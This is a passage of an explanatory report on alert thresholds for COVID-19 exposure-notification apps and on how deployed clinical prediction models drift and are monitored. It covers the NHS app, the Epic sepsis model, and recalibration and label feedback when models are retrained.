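The hardest part of the cost rule is weighing illness and death against lost freedom and income. Petrie and Masel (2021), in *The economic value of quarantine is higher at lower case prevalence*, avoid that comparison by weighing quarantine against general social distancing. They assume that a government uses distancing to hold the epidemic at a target rate of spread, and they ask how much distancing each quarantine makes unnecessary.

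In a town of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are infectious and not isolated, quarantining a person with a 1% chance of being infectious removes, on average, one part in 100,000 of the spread. Everyone else can then increase their contacts by one part in 100,000 with no change in the epidemic. Across the town, those increases add up to one person's contacts, which is what the quarantined person gives up. Quarantine is therefore worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1%, the share of people still moving around who are infectious.

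By this rule the threshold varies widely between places. Petrie and Masel estimate it at about 0.01% for British Columbia and 0.6% for North Dakota in October 2020. At 0.01%, quarantining a whole school or workplace would be justified if it isolated one more infected person than ordinary tracing would have found. The threshold hardly depends on how contagious the virus is. If total isolation is disproportionately harder to bear than partial distancing, the threshold rises by a factor of at most about four in the case they worked out.

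The threshold can also vary between individuals. Petrie and Masel multiply it by m/d, where m is how much staying at home burdens this person compared with the average, and d is how dangerous the person would be to others if infectious. A care worker with an m of 3 and a d of 6 would have half the usual threshold.

This reverses the conclusion from the 1% column above, where alerts did net harm because the ratio stayed at 20. At a threshold of 0.1%, a miss would count as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and alerting every recorded contact would be the best of the three options. When infection is rare, most alerts are false, but each infected person is also a larger share of the epidemic.

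The argument holds only while general distancing is in force and the government relaxes it as quarantine improves. Petrie and Masel consider the argument less valid once a disease is endemic. They also recognise that raising the threshold as cases rise means tracing less when the virus is spreading more, so they would use population-wide measures to bring the epidemic back under control.

### The riskiest half-hour or the whole exposure

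A well-chosen threshold can still give inconsistent decisions if the app compares the wrong quantity with it. The NHS app used the score of the riskiest window, but the probability of infection depends on the total across all windows. Fraser, Kendall and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiology of the NHS COVID-19 contact tracing app*, give the example of a contact with three windows that score 2, 8 and 4, for a total of 14. At 0.3% per unit of score, the riskiest window implies a 2.4% chance of a reported infection, and all three imply 4.1%.

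The gap matters most for long exposures at a distance. In the earlier comparison, the person who worked three metres from an index case all day had an infection probability of about 4.2% (an extrapolation below the measured range) and got no alert, while the stranger who sat two metres away for 17 minutes had a probability of 0.34% and got one. Alerting the stranger makes sense only if a miss is at least 294 times as bad as a false alarm, and not alerting the worker makes sense only if a miss is less than 23 times as bad, so no single weighting of the two errors justifies both decisions.

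Ferretti and colleagues found that total score and total duration ranked contacts only slightly better than the maximum did. But their data leave out every contact who had only low-scoring windows, for whom the totals and the maximum differ most. Adding up windows therefore probably helps more than they measured, though by how much is unknown.

Rules that combine several yes-or-no tests have a similar fault. Before alerting, most early apps required an infectious index case, at least 15 minutes of contact and a signal above some strength, according to Wilson, Aviles and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying SARS‐CoV‐2 Infection Risk Within the Google/Apple Exposure Notification Framework*. They estimate that an index case is about ten times as infectious at the peak as at the edges of the infectious period, and that a minute in the closest signal range carries twice the risk of a minute in the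 next. Ten minutes in the closest range with someone at the peak is therefore about 13 times as risky as 15 minutes in the next range with someone at the edge, but these rules can alert the second contact and not the first.

The software limits how exposures can be added up. Version 1 of the Google and Apple system stopped counting an exposure at 30 minutes. Version 2 removed that cap and adds up exposures within each day, from midnight to midnight in Coordinated Universal Time. In Arizona that day ends at 5 p.m., so a meeting from 4 to 6 p.m. counts as two one-hour exposures on separate days. Wilson and colleagues would also combine exposures across days by multiplying the probabilities of escaping infection, the same way they combine individual exposures.

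### How the NHS moved its threshold

The NHS app launched on 24 September 2020 with an alert threshold of 900 on its internal scale. The launch version added infectiousness to the score, and the team had planned to lower the threshold to 180 to account for this. According to its account on the government's healthtech blog (2020), the team did not make this change at launch. For five weeks, the app therefore sent fewer alerts than intended. The BBC's *NHS Covid-19 app to issue more self-isolate alerts* connects the higher threshold with the Health Secretary's concern about false alerts sending people home.

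On 29 October 2020 the team set the threshold to 120, below the planned 180, because a new method of estimating distance had made them more confident in the scores. They lowered it again on 17 December. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the October change led to 2.9 times as many alerts per index case and raised the estimated preventive effect by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. By those figures, the additional alerts were on average 74% to 95% as effective as alerts under the old setting. If the old alerts were clearly worth sending, most of the new ones probably were too.

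That is some of the best evidence from any app on the effect of a threshold, because the delay was accidental, not a response to the epidemic. It does not isolate the threshold's effect, however, because the same update brought better distance estimates, which would have made alerts more accurate at any threshold.

The opposite pressure came in July 2021, when quarantine requests from the app and human tracers were at their peak. The app sent almost 700,000 alerts in one week, according to The Independent's *NHS app notifications*, and industries short of staff pressed ministers to act. The BBC's *NHS Covid-19 app in England and Wales tweaked to notify fewer contacts* reports that the government considered making the app less sensitive but ruled it out. Instead, from 2 August, when someone without symptoms tested positive, the app looked back two days before the test rather than five.

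The government's press release, *NHS COVID-19 app updated to notify fewer contacts to isolate*, said the app would still alert the same number of high-risk contacts. But the app no longer scored encounters three to five days before the test, so this could be true only if none of those encounters had been high-risk. Some people without symptoms test several days after they become infectious, and the updated app would have missed their earlier contacts. The update reduced false positives but increased missed detections, even though the threshold did not change.

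From 16 August, fully vaccinated contacts in England no longer had to isolate and were advised to take a PCR (laboratory) test. A false alarm now meant a swab for them instead of days at home, so by the cost rule their threshold should have fallen, but the app kept the threshold at 1.11 for everyone.

In the United States, health authorities using the Google and Apple system could adjust bucket weights as well as thresholds. WeHealth, an app developer, said many of them switched from the Narrower Net settings to the Wider Net. LFPH (2021), an open-source public health group that published recommended settings, wrote that the most successful jurisdictions had regularly reviewed their data and made adjustments. This is an impression from people close to the work, and authorities with the staff for regular reviews probably also ran better programmes in other ways.

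### One hour, or a milder alert

The NHS data allow a rough test of a much stricter rule, which would alert people only after an hour of exposure. Ferretti and colleagues found that 82% of the transmissions the app detected came from exposures longer than an hour, and they conclude that this rule would have kept more than 80% of contact tracing's effect. The median exposure was 40 minutes and the upper quartile was 1.6 hours, so the rule would have removed between half and three-quarters of the alerts.

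The saving is large, but the 80% probably makes the rule look better than it is. It includes the 41% of transmissions that went to household contacts, who all had more than an hour of exposure and mostly did not need an alert. About 70% of the other transmissions involved more than an hour of exposure, so the stricter rule would have missed nearly a third of the cases in which an alert was most likely to tell people something they did not know. The hour also counts only windows that scored above the threshold, so it is not the same as an hour in the same room.

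At a reported infection rate of 1.1% per hour of exposure, one hour carries a 2% to 3% chance of infection after allowing for unreported cases. Starting quarantine at one hour implies that a missed infection is roughly 30 to 45 times as bad as a needless quarantine, whereas the app's actual threshold implied a ratio of 100 to 150. Someone who accepts the higher ratio should reject the one-hour rule, even though it would send fewer alerts.

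A milder alert avoids part of this trade-off. Ferretti and colleagues modelled "amber" notices, which ask contacts at intermediate risk to take a PCR test without quarantining. In their illustrative programme, the best split between amber and quarantine notices cut costs by 30% to 50% for a similar effect on the epidemic, or increased the effect by 30% to 50% for a similar cost.

This follows from the cost rule. Suppose a miss does as much harm as 200 days of needless quarantine and a quarantine lasts ten days, which gives the ratio of 20 and the threshold of 4.8%. Suppose also that a test catches 70% of infections and imposes a burden equal to half a day of quarantine. Testing is better than doing nothing above an infection probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 140), or 0.36%. Quarantine prevents the remaining 60 days' worth of harm but adds 9.5 days of burden, so it is better than testing only above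 9.5 / (9.5 + 60), or 13.7%. Contacts between 4.8% and 13.7% are therefore tested instead of quarantined, and those between 0.36% and 4.8% are tested instead of getting no alert.

The costs in this example are invented, and the modelled saving depends on people taking the test. If only half of amber recipients took it, the test would catch 35% of infections and the quarantine threshold would fall to about 7%, assuming people fully obeyed quarantine notices.

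### Matching the length of quarantine to the risk

Wilson and colleagues also use a threshold to decide when quarantine ends. Their method estimates the probability that a contact is infectious now or will be later, given no symptoms so far. Each day without symptoms lowers this probability, which falls about elevenfold over 14 days if 20% of infections never cause symptoms. The contact stays in quarantine until the probability drops below the threshold, so riskier exposures lead to longer quarantines.

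In their model, fifteen minutes close to someone around the time their symptoms start carries an initial risk of 1.1%. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.13% because it gives such a contact a 14-day quarantine, which matches the standard advice. Under the same threshold, a contact with an initial risk of 0.2% would quarantine for five days. With a threshold of 0.5%, the riskier contact would quarantine for seven days and the other not at all. At North Dakota's threshold of 0.6%, even close contacts outside the household would need less than the standard two weeks.

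A negative test shortens the quarantine further. If the test misses 30% of infections, a negative result cuts a 1.1% risk to 0.33%. The length of quarantine also depends on the assumed share of infections without symptoms. At 50%, which might apply to a group of young people, the 15-minute contact would need 16 days of quarantine, or 13 with a negative test on the fifth day.

These probabilities depend on a rough calibration. Wilson and colleagues had no app data on infections, so they scaled the risk so that eight hours of the closest contact at peak infectiousness gives a 30% chance of infection, which is an estimate for household contacts. For 15 minutes within a metre of a highly infectious person, the NHS formula gives about 3%, even though it counts only reported infections and averages over a largely vaccinated population. The researchers point out that calibration errors rarely change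 which of two contacts is riskier. But these errors do change who crosses a fixed threshold, so the 0.13% threshold would be arbitrary if an agency used it without the underlying model.

The University of Arizona piloted parts of this system in the Covid Watch app. Health authorities could choose either a fixed 14-day quarantine above a threshold or the variable-length quarantine. The evidence for the variable option comes from the model, not from a comparison of how people behaved or how many infections followed under each option.

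### How people respond to frequent alerts

Frequent false alarms could make people ignore alerts or delete the app, and estimates of the harm from a false positive should include that. In early 2021 Wilson and colleagues suggested that areas with many infections might raise the threshold if the number of alerts seemed likely to drive users away, but added that nobody had yet reported users leaving for this reason.

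The nearest evidence is from summer 2021, when the number of phones with the NHS app's contact tracing switched on peaked at 13.9 million in late June, then fell steadily to 10.6 million by 24 September. Kendall and colleagues suggest that the large number of alerts and the hostile press coverage of the "pingdemic" may have caused the decline. Because the app records an encounter only if both people have contact tracing switched on, a fall of that size cuts the share of encounters it can record by about 42%.

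Alerts had also become less informative. In May 2021 the odds of reporting a positive test were 77 times as high for recently alerted users as for others, but the ratio fell sharply in June and July. Kendall and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the rise in infections among everyone else. Users who deleted the app after an alert, and so never reported their positive test, could explain part of it.

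This does not show that false alarms caused people to leave. Many had installed the app to check in at pubs and other venues, and restrictions were ending in the same weeks. The total number of users also does not show whether the people who left had received alerts. An agency could test whether alerts caused people to leave by comparing deletions among users just above and just below the alert threshold, who had nearly identical exposures, but the NHS app sent no exposure data from anyone below it.

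A rough calculation suggests that deletions alone would not have justified a much higher threshold. The estimated 1 million cases averted in the first year, spread over 7 million alerts, equal 0.14 cases per alert. About 12 million phones were tracing contacts, and each deletion also made the app less useful to other users, so losing one user for half a year would have led to about 0.08 more cases. If 5% of alerted users had deleted the app, that would have added 0.004 cases per alert. Even if 50% had, it would have added 0.04, less than a third of the number averted. The calculation uses averages, though, and alerts near the threshold prevented fewer cases than the average alert. It also leaves out users who keep the app and ignore it, an effect that nobody has measured for these apps.

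### Public rules and individual probabilities

A fixed public rule such as two metres for 15 minutes has advantages that net benefit omits. People can remember it, human tracers can apply it from an interview, and someone told to stay at home can check whether it applies to them. It also treats everyone with the same exposure alike. A threshold on individual probability that included background risk could send one passenger home and let another go to work after the same train journey because they live in different towns. With the m/d adjustment, the decision would also depend on their jobs. These differences may be efficient, but an agency would have to defend them to people who lose income as a result.

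Individual probabilities are a better basis for alerts where the fixed rule is badly wrong, as it is for the worker three metres away. Wilson and colleagues argue that using them also prevents more transmission per day of quarantine. But they can give odd results when infection is widespread. In January 2021 about 5% of people in Arizona were infected, while the highest risk that version 1 of the Google and Apple system could assign to an exposure was 3.81%. An app user could have been sent into quarantine over an exposure that carried a lower risk than an average resident's chance of already being infected. Wilson and colleagues think general restrictions are the better response in that situation.

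In the NHS results, duration and background risk alone predicted infection almost as well as machine learning did, which weakens the case for individual probabilities. A public rule based on total time near an index case would therefore keep most of the accuracy, and Ferretti and colleagues note that people can usually recall how long they spent with someone. The rule would also cover the worker who sits three metres away all day, if time at that distance counted.

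The NHS published its scoring method but said that the threshold might change with the transmission rate, lockdown measures, uptake of the app and users' willingness to follow the advice. An agency that retrains its model may also adjust the threshold to limit how much its own alerts affect the next round of labels. Publishing the cost ratio with each new threshold would let outsiders see whether the threshold changed because of new evidence about risk or a new judgement about whom to burden.

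## Noticing when a deployed model has gone out of date

A well-chosen notification threshold can produce the wrong alerts a few months later, because it applies to predicted probabilities and the link between an exposure record and an infection keeps changing. Drift is any change in the disease, the people or the way data are recorded that makes a fixed model less accurate. The best evidence on how fast drift happens comes from hospital prediction models, whose users record an outcome for nearly every patient.

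### Kinds of drift and the errors they cause

A fixed model overestimates background risk when infection becomes rarer in the community, and more of its alerts are false. When infection becomes more common, the model underestimates risk and misses some contacts who should get an alert.

A new variant or a vaccine changes the risk per exposure, which is the constant μ in the dose-response formula. At μ = 0.003 and with no background risk, a risk threshold of 4.8% corresponds to a score cut-off of 16.4. If a variant doubles μ, the cut-off should fall to 8.2. Until the agency lowers it, the app misses contacts who score between 8.2 and 16.4, whose true risk is between 4.8% and 9.4%. If vaccination halves μ, contacts who score between 16.4 and 32.8 get alerts at a true risk of only 2.4% to 4.8%. Neither change affects the ranking of contacts, but a variant that spread further through the air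 would, because more infections would come from distant exposures, which receive low scores.

Testing and reporting habits can change even when the disease does not. If free tests end and half as many infected contacts report a result, the app still makes the same errors, but the positive predictive value calculated from reports falls by half. If an agency mistakes this drop for the disease becoming less infectious and lowers the predicted risks, the app will miss more infections.

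A model can also go out of date when the way its data are recorded changes. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that updates its records software, after which the same information reaches the model in a different format. Google's recalibration of Bluetooth readings in June 2020, which apparently made the same signal read about 12 dB stronger, could have changed an exposure model's inputs in a similar way.

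*DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023), which describes Stanford's system for running models inside hospital records, uses the standard names for these changes. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, and concept shift is a change in the outcome for the same inputs. A vaccine and a fall in reporting both look like concept shift in an app's data, so an agency needs outside information to tell them apart. Two useful sources are test reports from users who got no alert and a survey that tests a random sample of the population.

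| What changed | Positive tests among users without an alert | Extra positive tests among alerted users | Infections in a random survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer infected people in the community | Fall | No change | Fall |
| Less risk per exposure | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Fewer people report tests | Fall | Fall | No change |

"Extra" here means the share of alerted users who test positive minus the same share among users without an alert. In a real epidemic, several of these changes can happen in the same month, which makes the pattern much harder to interpret.

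### Correcting for a change in prevalence

If the only change is in how common infection is, an agency can correct the model without refitting it. Suppose it trained the model when 3% of contacts were infected, and the model gives a contact a 10% risk. If the infected share falls to 1%, the agency multiplies the contact's odds by the new odds of infection divided by the old ones:

(0.01 / 0.99) ÷ (0.03 / 0.97) = 0.327

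The correction lowers the contact's odds from 0.111 to 0.036, a probability of 3.5%. This is below the 4.8% threshold, so the contact no longer gets an alert. Without the correction, the app would alert people whose true risk was as low as 1.6%. If the infected share rose to 10% instead, the correction would multiply the odds by 3.6, and a contact with a predicted risk of 2% would have a true risk of 6.8%.

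Statisticians call this kind of adjustment intercept-only recalibration, because it adds one constant to everyone's log-odds. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes its use on a model that predicts coronary aneurysms in patients with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The aneurysms occurred in 2.4% of patients in one city and 9.7% in another.

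The correction assumes that only the mix of infected and uninfected people has changed, and that the records within each group look the same as before. This assumption can easily fail for contacts of a confirmed case. Suppose the contact's 10% risk combines a 2% background risk with an 8.2% risk from one long exposure. Infection in the community then falls until background risk is close to zero, and the infected share of contacts drops from 3% to 1%. The long exposure is just as dangerous as before, so the true risk is 8.2%. Correcting it to 3.5% would remove an alert that the contact should get. It is better to lower the background term in the formula, as the NHS analysis did by estimating it from recent local test reports.

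Multiplying the odds to match the new prevalence also fails when infection becomes more common because people have riskier exposures, since the model already gives those people higher risks. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* shows this with a score kept unchanged from 2015. By 2021, the share of adolescents with a suicide attempt had risen from 8.6% to 10.2%. Risk factors had also become more common, so the score's average prediction rose to 9.9% without any adjustment. The correction would have counted most of the rise twice.

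A fall in reporting is the most dangerous case for an infection app. If the reported share falls from 3% to 1% because people stop sending in results, the correction cuts every predicted risk by about two-thirds while the true risks stay the same.

### What to monitor

The alert rate, the share of contacts who get an alert, is available the same day. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from a widely used sepsis model jumped at the start of the pandemic, although hospitals had fewer patients after cancelling elective surgery. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) puts the increase at 43% and reports that staff temporarily switched the model off. The alert rate cannot show whether the extra alerts were wrong, and it stays flat when a variant doubles the risk of each exposure, because the phones still record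 the same encounters.

Positive predictive value measures false alarms directly, but it cannot be calculated until outcomes are known, and it changes with prevalence. The calibration intercept and slope measure two different errors in the predicted probabilities. *Perioperative risk scores* explains that the intercept compares the average predicted risk with the observed rate. An intercept below zero means the model overestimates risk, which leads to false positives, and one above zero means it underestimates risk, which leads to missed detections.

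The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are spread out correctly, and its ideal value is 1. A slope below 1 means that high predicted risks are too high and low ones too low. With a slope of 0.7, a contact whose predicted odds are twice another's has true odds only about 1.6 times as high. For a rare infection, the threshold usually lies well above the average risk, so a low slope mostly adds false positives.

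A COVID-19 model shows why an agency should track both numbers. *Cardiovascular vulnerability predicts hospitalisation in primary care* reports a test of a model that predicted which patients with suspected or confirmed COVID-19 would go to hospital. The share who did was 6.8% in the development data and 4.7% in the later data. In the later data, the model predicted 6.2% on average, against an observed 4.6%. The prevalence correction would have multiplied the odds by 0.68, close to the 0.72 implied by the fitted intercept. But the slope was 1.36, so the corrected risks would still have been too low for the highest-risk patients and too high for the lowest-risk patients.

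Intercept problems may be more common than structural drift, in which the weights of the inputs are wrong and the model needs refitting. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, a study of a Polish intensive-care registry from 2010 to 2020, calls intercept problems level drift. In the registry, 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patient characteristics and death differed between earlier and later years, yet the slope stayed near 1 and mainly the intercept moved. The changes in individual weights had partly cancelled out.

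A model can also go out of date for one group and not another, so each measure needs checking by group. For an infection app, the groups might be regions, phone models, age groups, or vaccinated and unvaccinated people.

### How long the evidence takes

Suppose an app's positive predictive value was 3.4% last season and the agency wants to know whether it has fallen to 2.4%. With a 5% chance of a false signal and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall, the number of alerted people it needs in each period is

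7.85 × (0.034 × 0.966 + 0.024 × 0.976) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 4,400

where 0.01 is the difference between the two values and 7.85 comes from the chosen error rates. All 4,400 need known outcomes. A fall half as large, to 2.9%, would take about 19,000 people per period. If infection were ten times rarer, the same proportional fall, from 0.34% to 0.24%, would take about 45,000.

The NHS app sent about 150,000 alerts a week in 2021, so it could have collected 4,400 alerts in a few hours, though it would then have had to wait up to two weeks for test results. A regional authority that sends 300 alerts a week would need 15 weeks to collect that many for each period, and the wave might be over by then. Splitting the data by age or vaccination causes a similar delay, because each group receives fewer alerts.

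A rise in missed detections takes longer to notice. To detect an increase from 0.5% to 0.7% in the infected share of contacts who received no alert, an agency would need outcomes for about 23,000 such contacts in each period compared, and most apps collected none. Frequent checks would also produce false signals of drift. An agency that compared each new week with last season at the 5% level would expect two or three a year even if the model's performance had not changed.

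Missing or late inputs can be detected immediately, without waiting for outcome labels. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which the models were not changed. One of them predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and its outcome labels arrived three to 14 days late. Across the four systems, missing and delayed inputs tracked the loss of calibration more closely than changes in patient demographics did, and often appeared before it. The study has a single author and does not identify the systems, so outsiders cannot easily check it, and it shows an association rather than a cause. Still, these signals are easy to collect, and for an exposure app they would include the share of scans that find no phones, the average signal strength for each phone model, and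 the share of index cases with no symptom date.

Some hospitals set triggers for revalidating a model in advance. *SMART*, a proposal for documenting clinical AI, gives an example plan with a quarterly check of calibration and of AUC by group, and a new validation if prevalence shifts by more than 10% or AUC drops below 0.72. This plan would suit a slowly changing condition, but in an epidemic, prevalence can move by 10% in a few days. The prevalence trigger would then fire constantly, while the AUC trigger might not fire at all.

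### Calibration usually fails before ranking

Kopanitsa's sepsis system had an AUC of 0.80 before deployment, 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that. Its calibration slope fell much faster, from 0.99 to 0.86 and then 0.69, and its intercept fell from 0.01 to −0.41. Someone monitoring only AUC would have seen almost no decline in the first six months, although the predicted risks were already too high.

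Other models show the same pattern over longer periods. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* followed a model of severe tooth loss, frozen in 2016, through surveys up to 2024. Its AUC fell only slightly, from 0.864 to 0.850, but by 2024 there were only 79 cases for every 100 it predicted. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested an emergency-department model on six years of later data. Its AUC was slightly higher than in training, at 0.875 against 0.860, but its forecast of the beds needed each day went from almost exact to wrong by about seven beds on average. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022.

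AUC is slow to respond because the patients at highest risk tend to stay the same people when the overall level of risk changes.

In the longest of these studies, Davis and colleagues trained models on 2013 surgery data from US veterans' hospitals to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They tested the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on nearly 1.6 million operations. Accuracy and calibration declined for all three. The readmission model changed most, while the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. A second set of models had a drift detector, which kept a running estimate of calibration error and raised a signal when recent errors grew. Over the ten years it led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, four of the pneumonia model and six of the readmission model. These came at irregular intervals, with several in 2020, so a fixed annual check would have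 been late for some and unnecessary in other years.

Results by sex were harder to interpret. The first test set contained only about 2,600 operations on women, and the pneumonia model's sensitivity was somewhere between 1 and 34 percentage points lower for them than for men. This model's calibration gap between men and women narrowed over time, but only because calibration got worse for men, so an agency that monitored only the gap would have recorded an improvement.

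### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scored each patient's sepsis risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals installed it, and it became the best-known case of a deployed infection model that disappointed its users.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At an alert score of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, as Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*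 reports. Counting each stay once, about one in eight stays with an alert was a true case. Doctors who reassessed patients every time the score passed 6 would have had to assess 109 to find one who developed sepsis within four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

Epic disputed the conclusions. A spokesperson told TechTarget that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital does before switching the model on, and had picked a threshold that flagged a broad group of patients. The spokesperson said that in real use the model would probably have found 183 patients whom doctors might otherwise have missed. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the model to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths.

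Raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and it would not have changed the AUC. The 183 patients amount to one for every 38 stays with an alert. The Prisma result is an association, and other changes in sepsis care could have contributed to it. Epic's strongest defence came from one of the Michigan researchers, who said that the company's own analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes.

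Later studies supported the critics on the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's tools did worse in outside tests than in the company's own, and the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, according to TechTarget. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. These tests compared places, not years, so they don't show drift in the strict sense. But a hospital that relied on the vendor's figures would have overestimated the model's accuracy from the first day, and only its own monitoring could have shown the error.

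Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, built from many small decision trees, which hospitals can refit to their own records. The first version had used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. This may be why researchers quoted in *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) concluded that the score tended to rise long after doctors had acted.

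Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The old version ran silently on the same patients and had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for the new one. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy silently in nine hospitals, so its alerts could not affect treatment. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local training in three hospitals near Boston.

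The last column of the table gives the odds multiplier (sensitivity divided by the false positive rate) so that readers can compare hospitals with different sepsis rates.

| Test | Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Alerted patients per true case | Odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | First | 0.63 | 33% | 8 | 2 |
| Wong and colleagues | Second, tuned locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (fixed by design) | 4–8 | 3.5–15 |
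| Dutta and colleagues | Second, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 9 | 4 |
| Tuttle and colleagues | Second, not tuned | 0.86 | 62% | 7 | 5 |

The second version is clearly better, but the number of alerted patients per true case hardly improved in two of the three newer tests, partly because sepsis was less than half as common there as in the Michigan data. Dutta and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 19%, with sepsis in 2.9% of visits. These figures nearly match the illustrative classifier, which has 80% sensitivity and a 20% false positive rate when 3% of patients are infected.

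In the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have missed many cases or doubled its alerts. Their figures leave out the 10% to 30% of sepsis patients who met the criteria in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Dutta and colleagues found AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same model and patients under three official definitions of sepsis, so a hospital that changes its definition can immediately see apparent drift. They detected no real drift over about six months, but they tracked only AUC and a related ranking measure each week, so calibration may have changed.

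Tuttle and colleagues showed that measured performance can depend as much on the unit of counting as on the model. Per patient, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked each hourly score against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The per-patient method uses the highest score shortly before sepsis for patients who develop it and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else, and patients without sepsis have shorter stays in which to trigger a false alarm. An exposure app that scores many windows per person can likewise be evaluated per person or per window, and an agency has to use the same method over time or a change of method will look like drift.

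Healthcare organisations can keep using an old model after a better one is released. Wong and colleagues report that in August 2025, 95 organisations used the second version, while more than 100 still used the first.

### When treatment hides the outcome

A model is harder to monitor when its alerts lead to effective treatment. If the treatment prevents the predicted illness, the alert looks like a false positive in the record. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose accuracy never changed while its alerts led to more treatment. When the share of patients treated rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and measured positive predictive value about 65% too low. A hospital relying on these figures might abandon a model that was helping patients.

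One remedy is to estimate how many illnesses the extra treatment prevented and add them back. Suppose a model alerts on 200 of 1,000 patients, and the number treated rises from 100 to 200. If treatment lowers a patient's chance of illness by 20 percentage points, the extra 100 treatments prevent 20 illnesses. If 20 alerted patients and 8 others still fall ill, the measured positive predictive value is 20/200, or 10%, and the measured sensitivity is 20/28, or 71%. Adding back the 20 prevented cases raises positive predictive value to 20% and sensitivity to 83%. The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alert who stay well, is 99% either way, because the alerts did not change those patients' treatment. A fall in negative predictive value is therefore a useful warning sign, since successful treatment cannot cause it.

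The method needs an estimate of the treatment's effect that isn't biased by hidden differences between treated and untreated patients, and no data can rule out such differences. It also assumes one prediction per patient, so it does not yet fit a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes, and Ansari and colleagues tested it only in simulations. A more direct alternative is to withhold alerts from a random group of patients and measure the model's performance on them. Ansari and colleagues object that once doctors rely on the alerts, withholding them could put those patients at risk.

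An exposure notification seldom hides its outcome in this way, because the contact has usually caught or escaped the infection before the phone sends the alert. Quarantine then protects other people but doesn't change whether the contact is infected. The exception would be a drug that stops an infection if the contact takes it soon after exposure. The alert does affect who takes a test, which changes the labels an agency would use to retrain the model.

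## Retraining on outcomes the model has influenced

The usual remedy for an out-of-date model is to refit it to recent records. If the model was in use while those records accumulated, its alerts affected them by changing who was tested or treated. Label feedback is the effect of a model's alerts on the labels later used to retrain it.

A model's alerts can affect the data used to retrain it in three ways. They can change who takes a test, so some infections never enter the data. Acting on a wrong alert can cause the predicted outcome. Acting on a correct alert can prevent the outcome, which makes the alert look false.

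The timing of an alert largely determines which of these a model faces. An exposure alert usually comes too late to change whether the contact is infected, so it mainly affects who takes a test. A hospital alert that a patient may deteriorate comes while staff can still prevent the deterioration or, if they respond badly, cause it. Nearly all the research on retraining concerns hospital models. For exposure apps, the best evidence is on who takes a test after an alert.

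### Infections that nobody tests for

Suppose 4% of contacts are infected in each of two groups. The phones in one group register Bluetooth signals as weaker than they are, so those exposures look distant and the app alerts only the other group. If 80% of the alerted contacts and 30% of the others take a test, the records will show infection rates of 3.2% and 1.2%, because developers usually count an untested person as uninfected. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) defines the recorded label as the true label multiplied by 1 if the person was tested and by 0 if not.

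A model retrained on these records will rate the alerted contacts as 2.7 times as risky as the rest, although the risks are equal. It will keep alerting the same people, and the next batch of records will show the same gap, so more data would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

The retrained risks are also too low for both groups. If the agency alerts contacts above 3.5%, the first retraining lowers the alerted group's predicted risk from 4% to 3.2%, and the app stops alerting them. Only 30% of them then take a test, and the second retraining gives both groups a predicted risk of 1.2%. The app now alerts nobody, although 4% of its contacts are infected. Selective testing therefore tends to increase missed detections, because every untested infection becomes a negative label and lowers the predicted risk of similar contacts.

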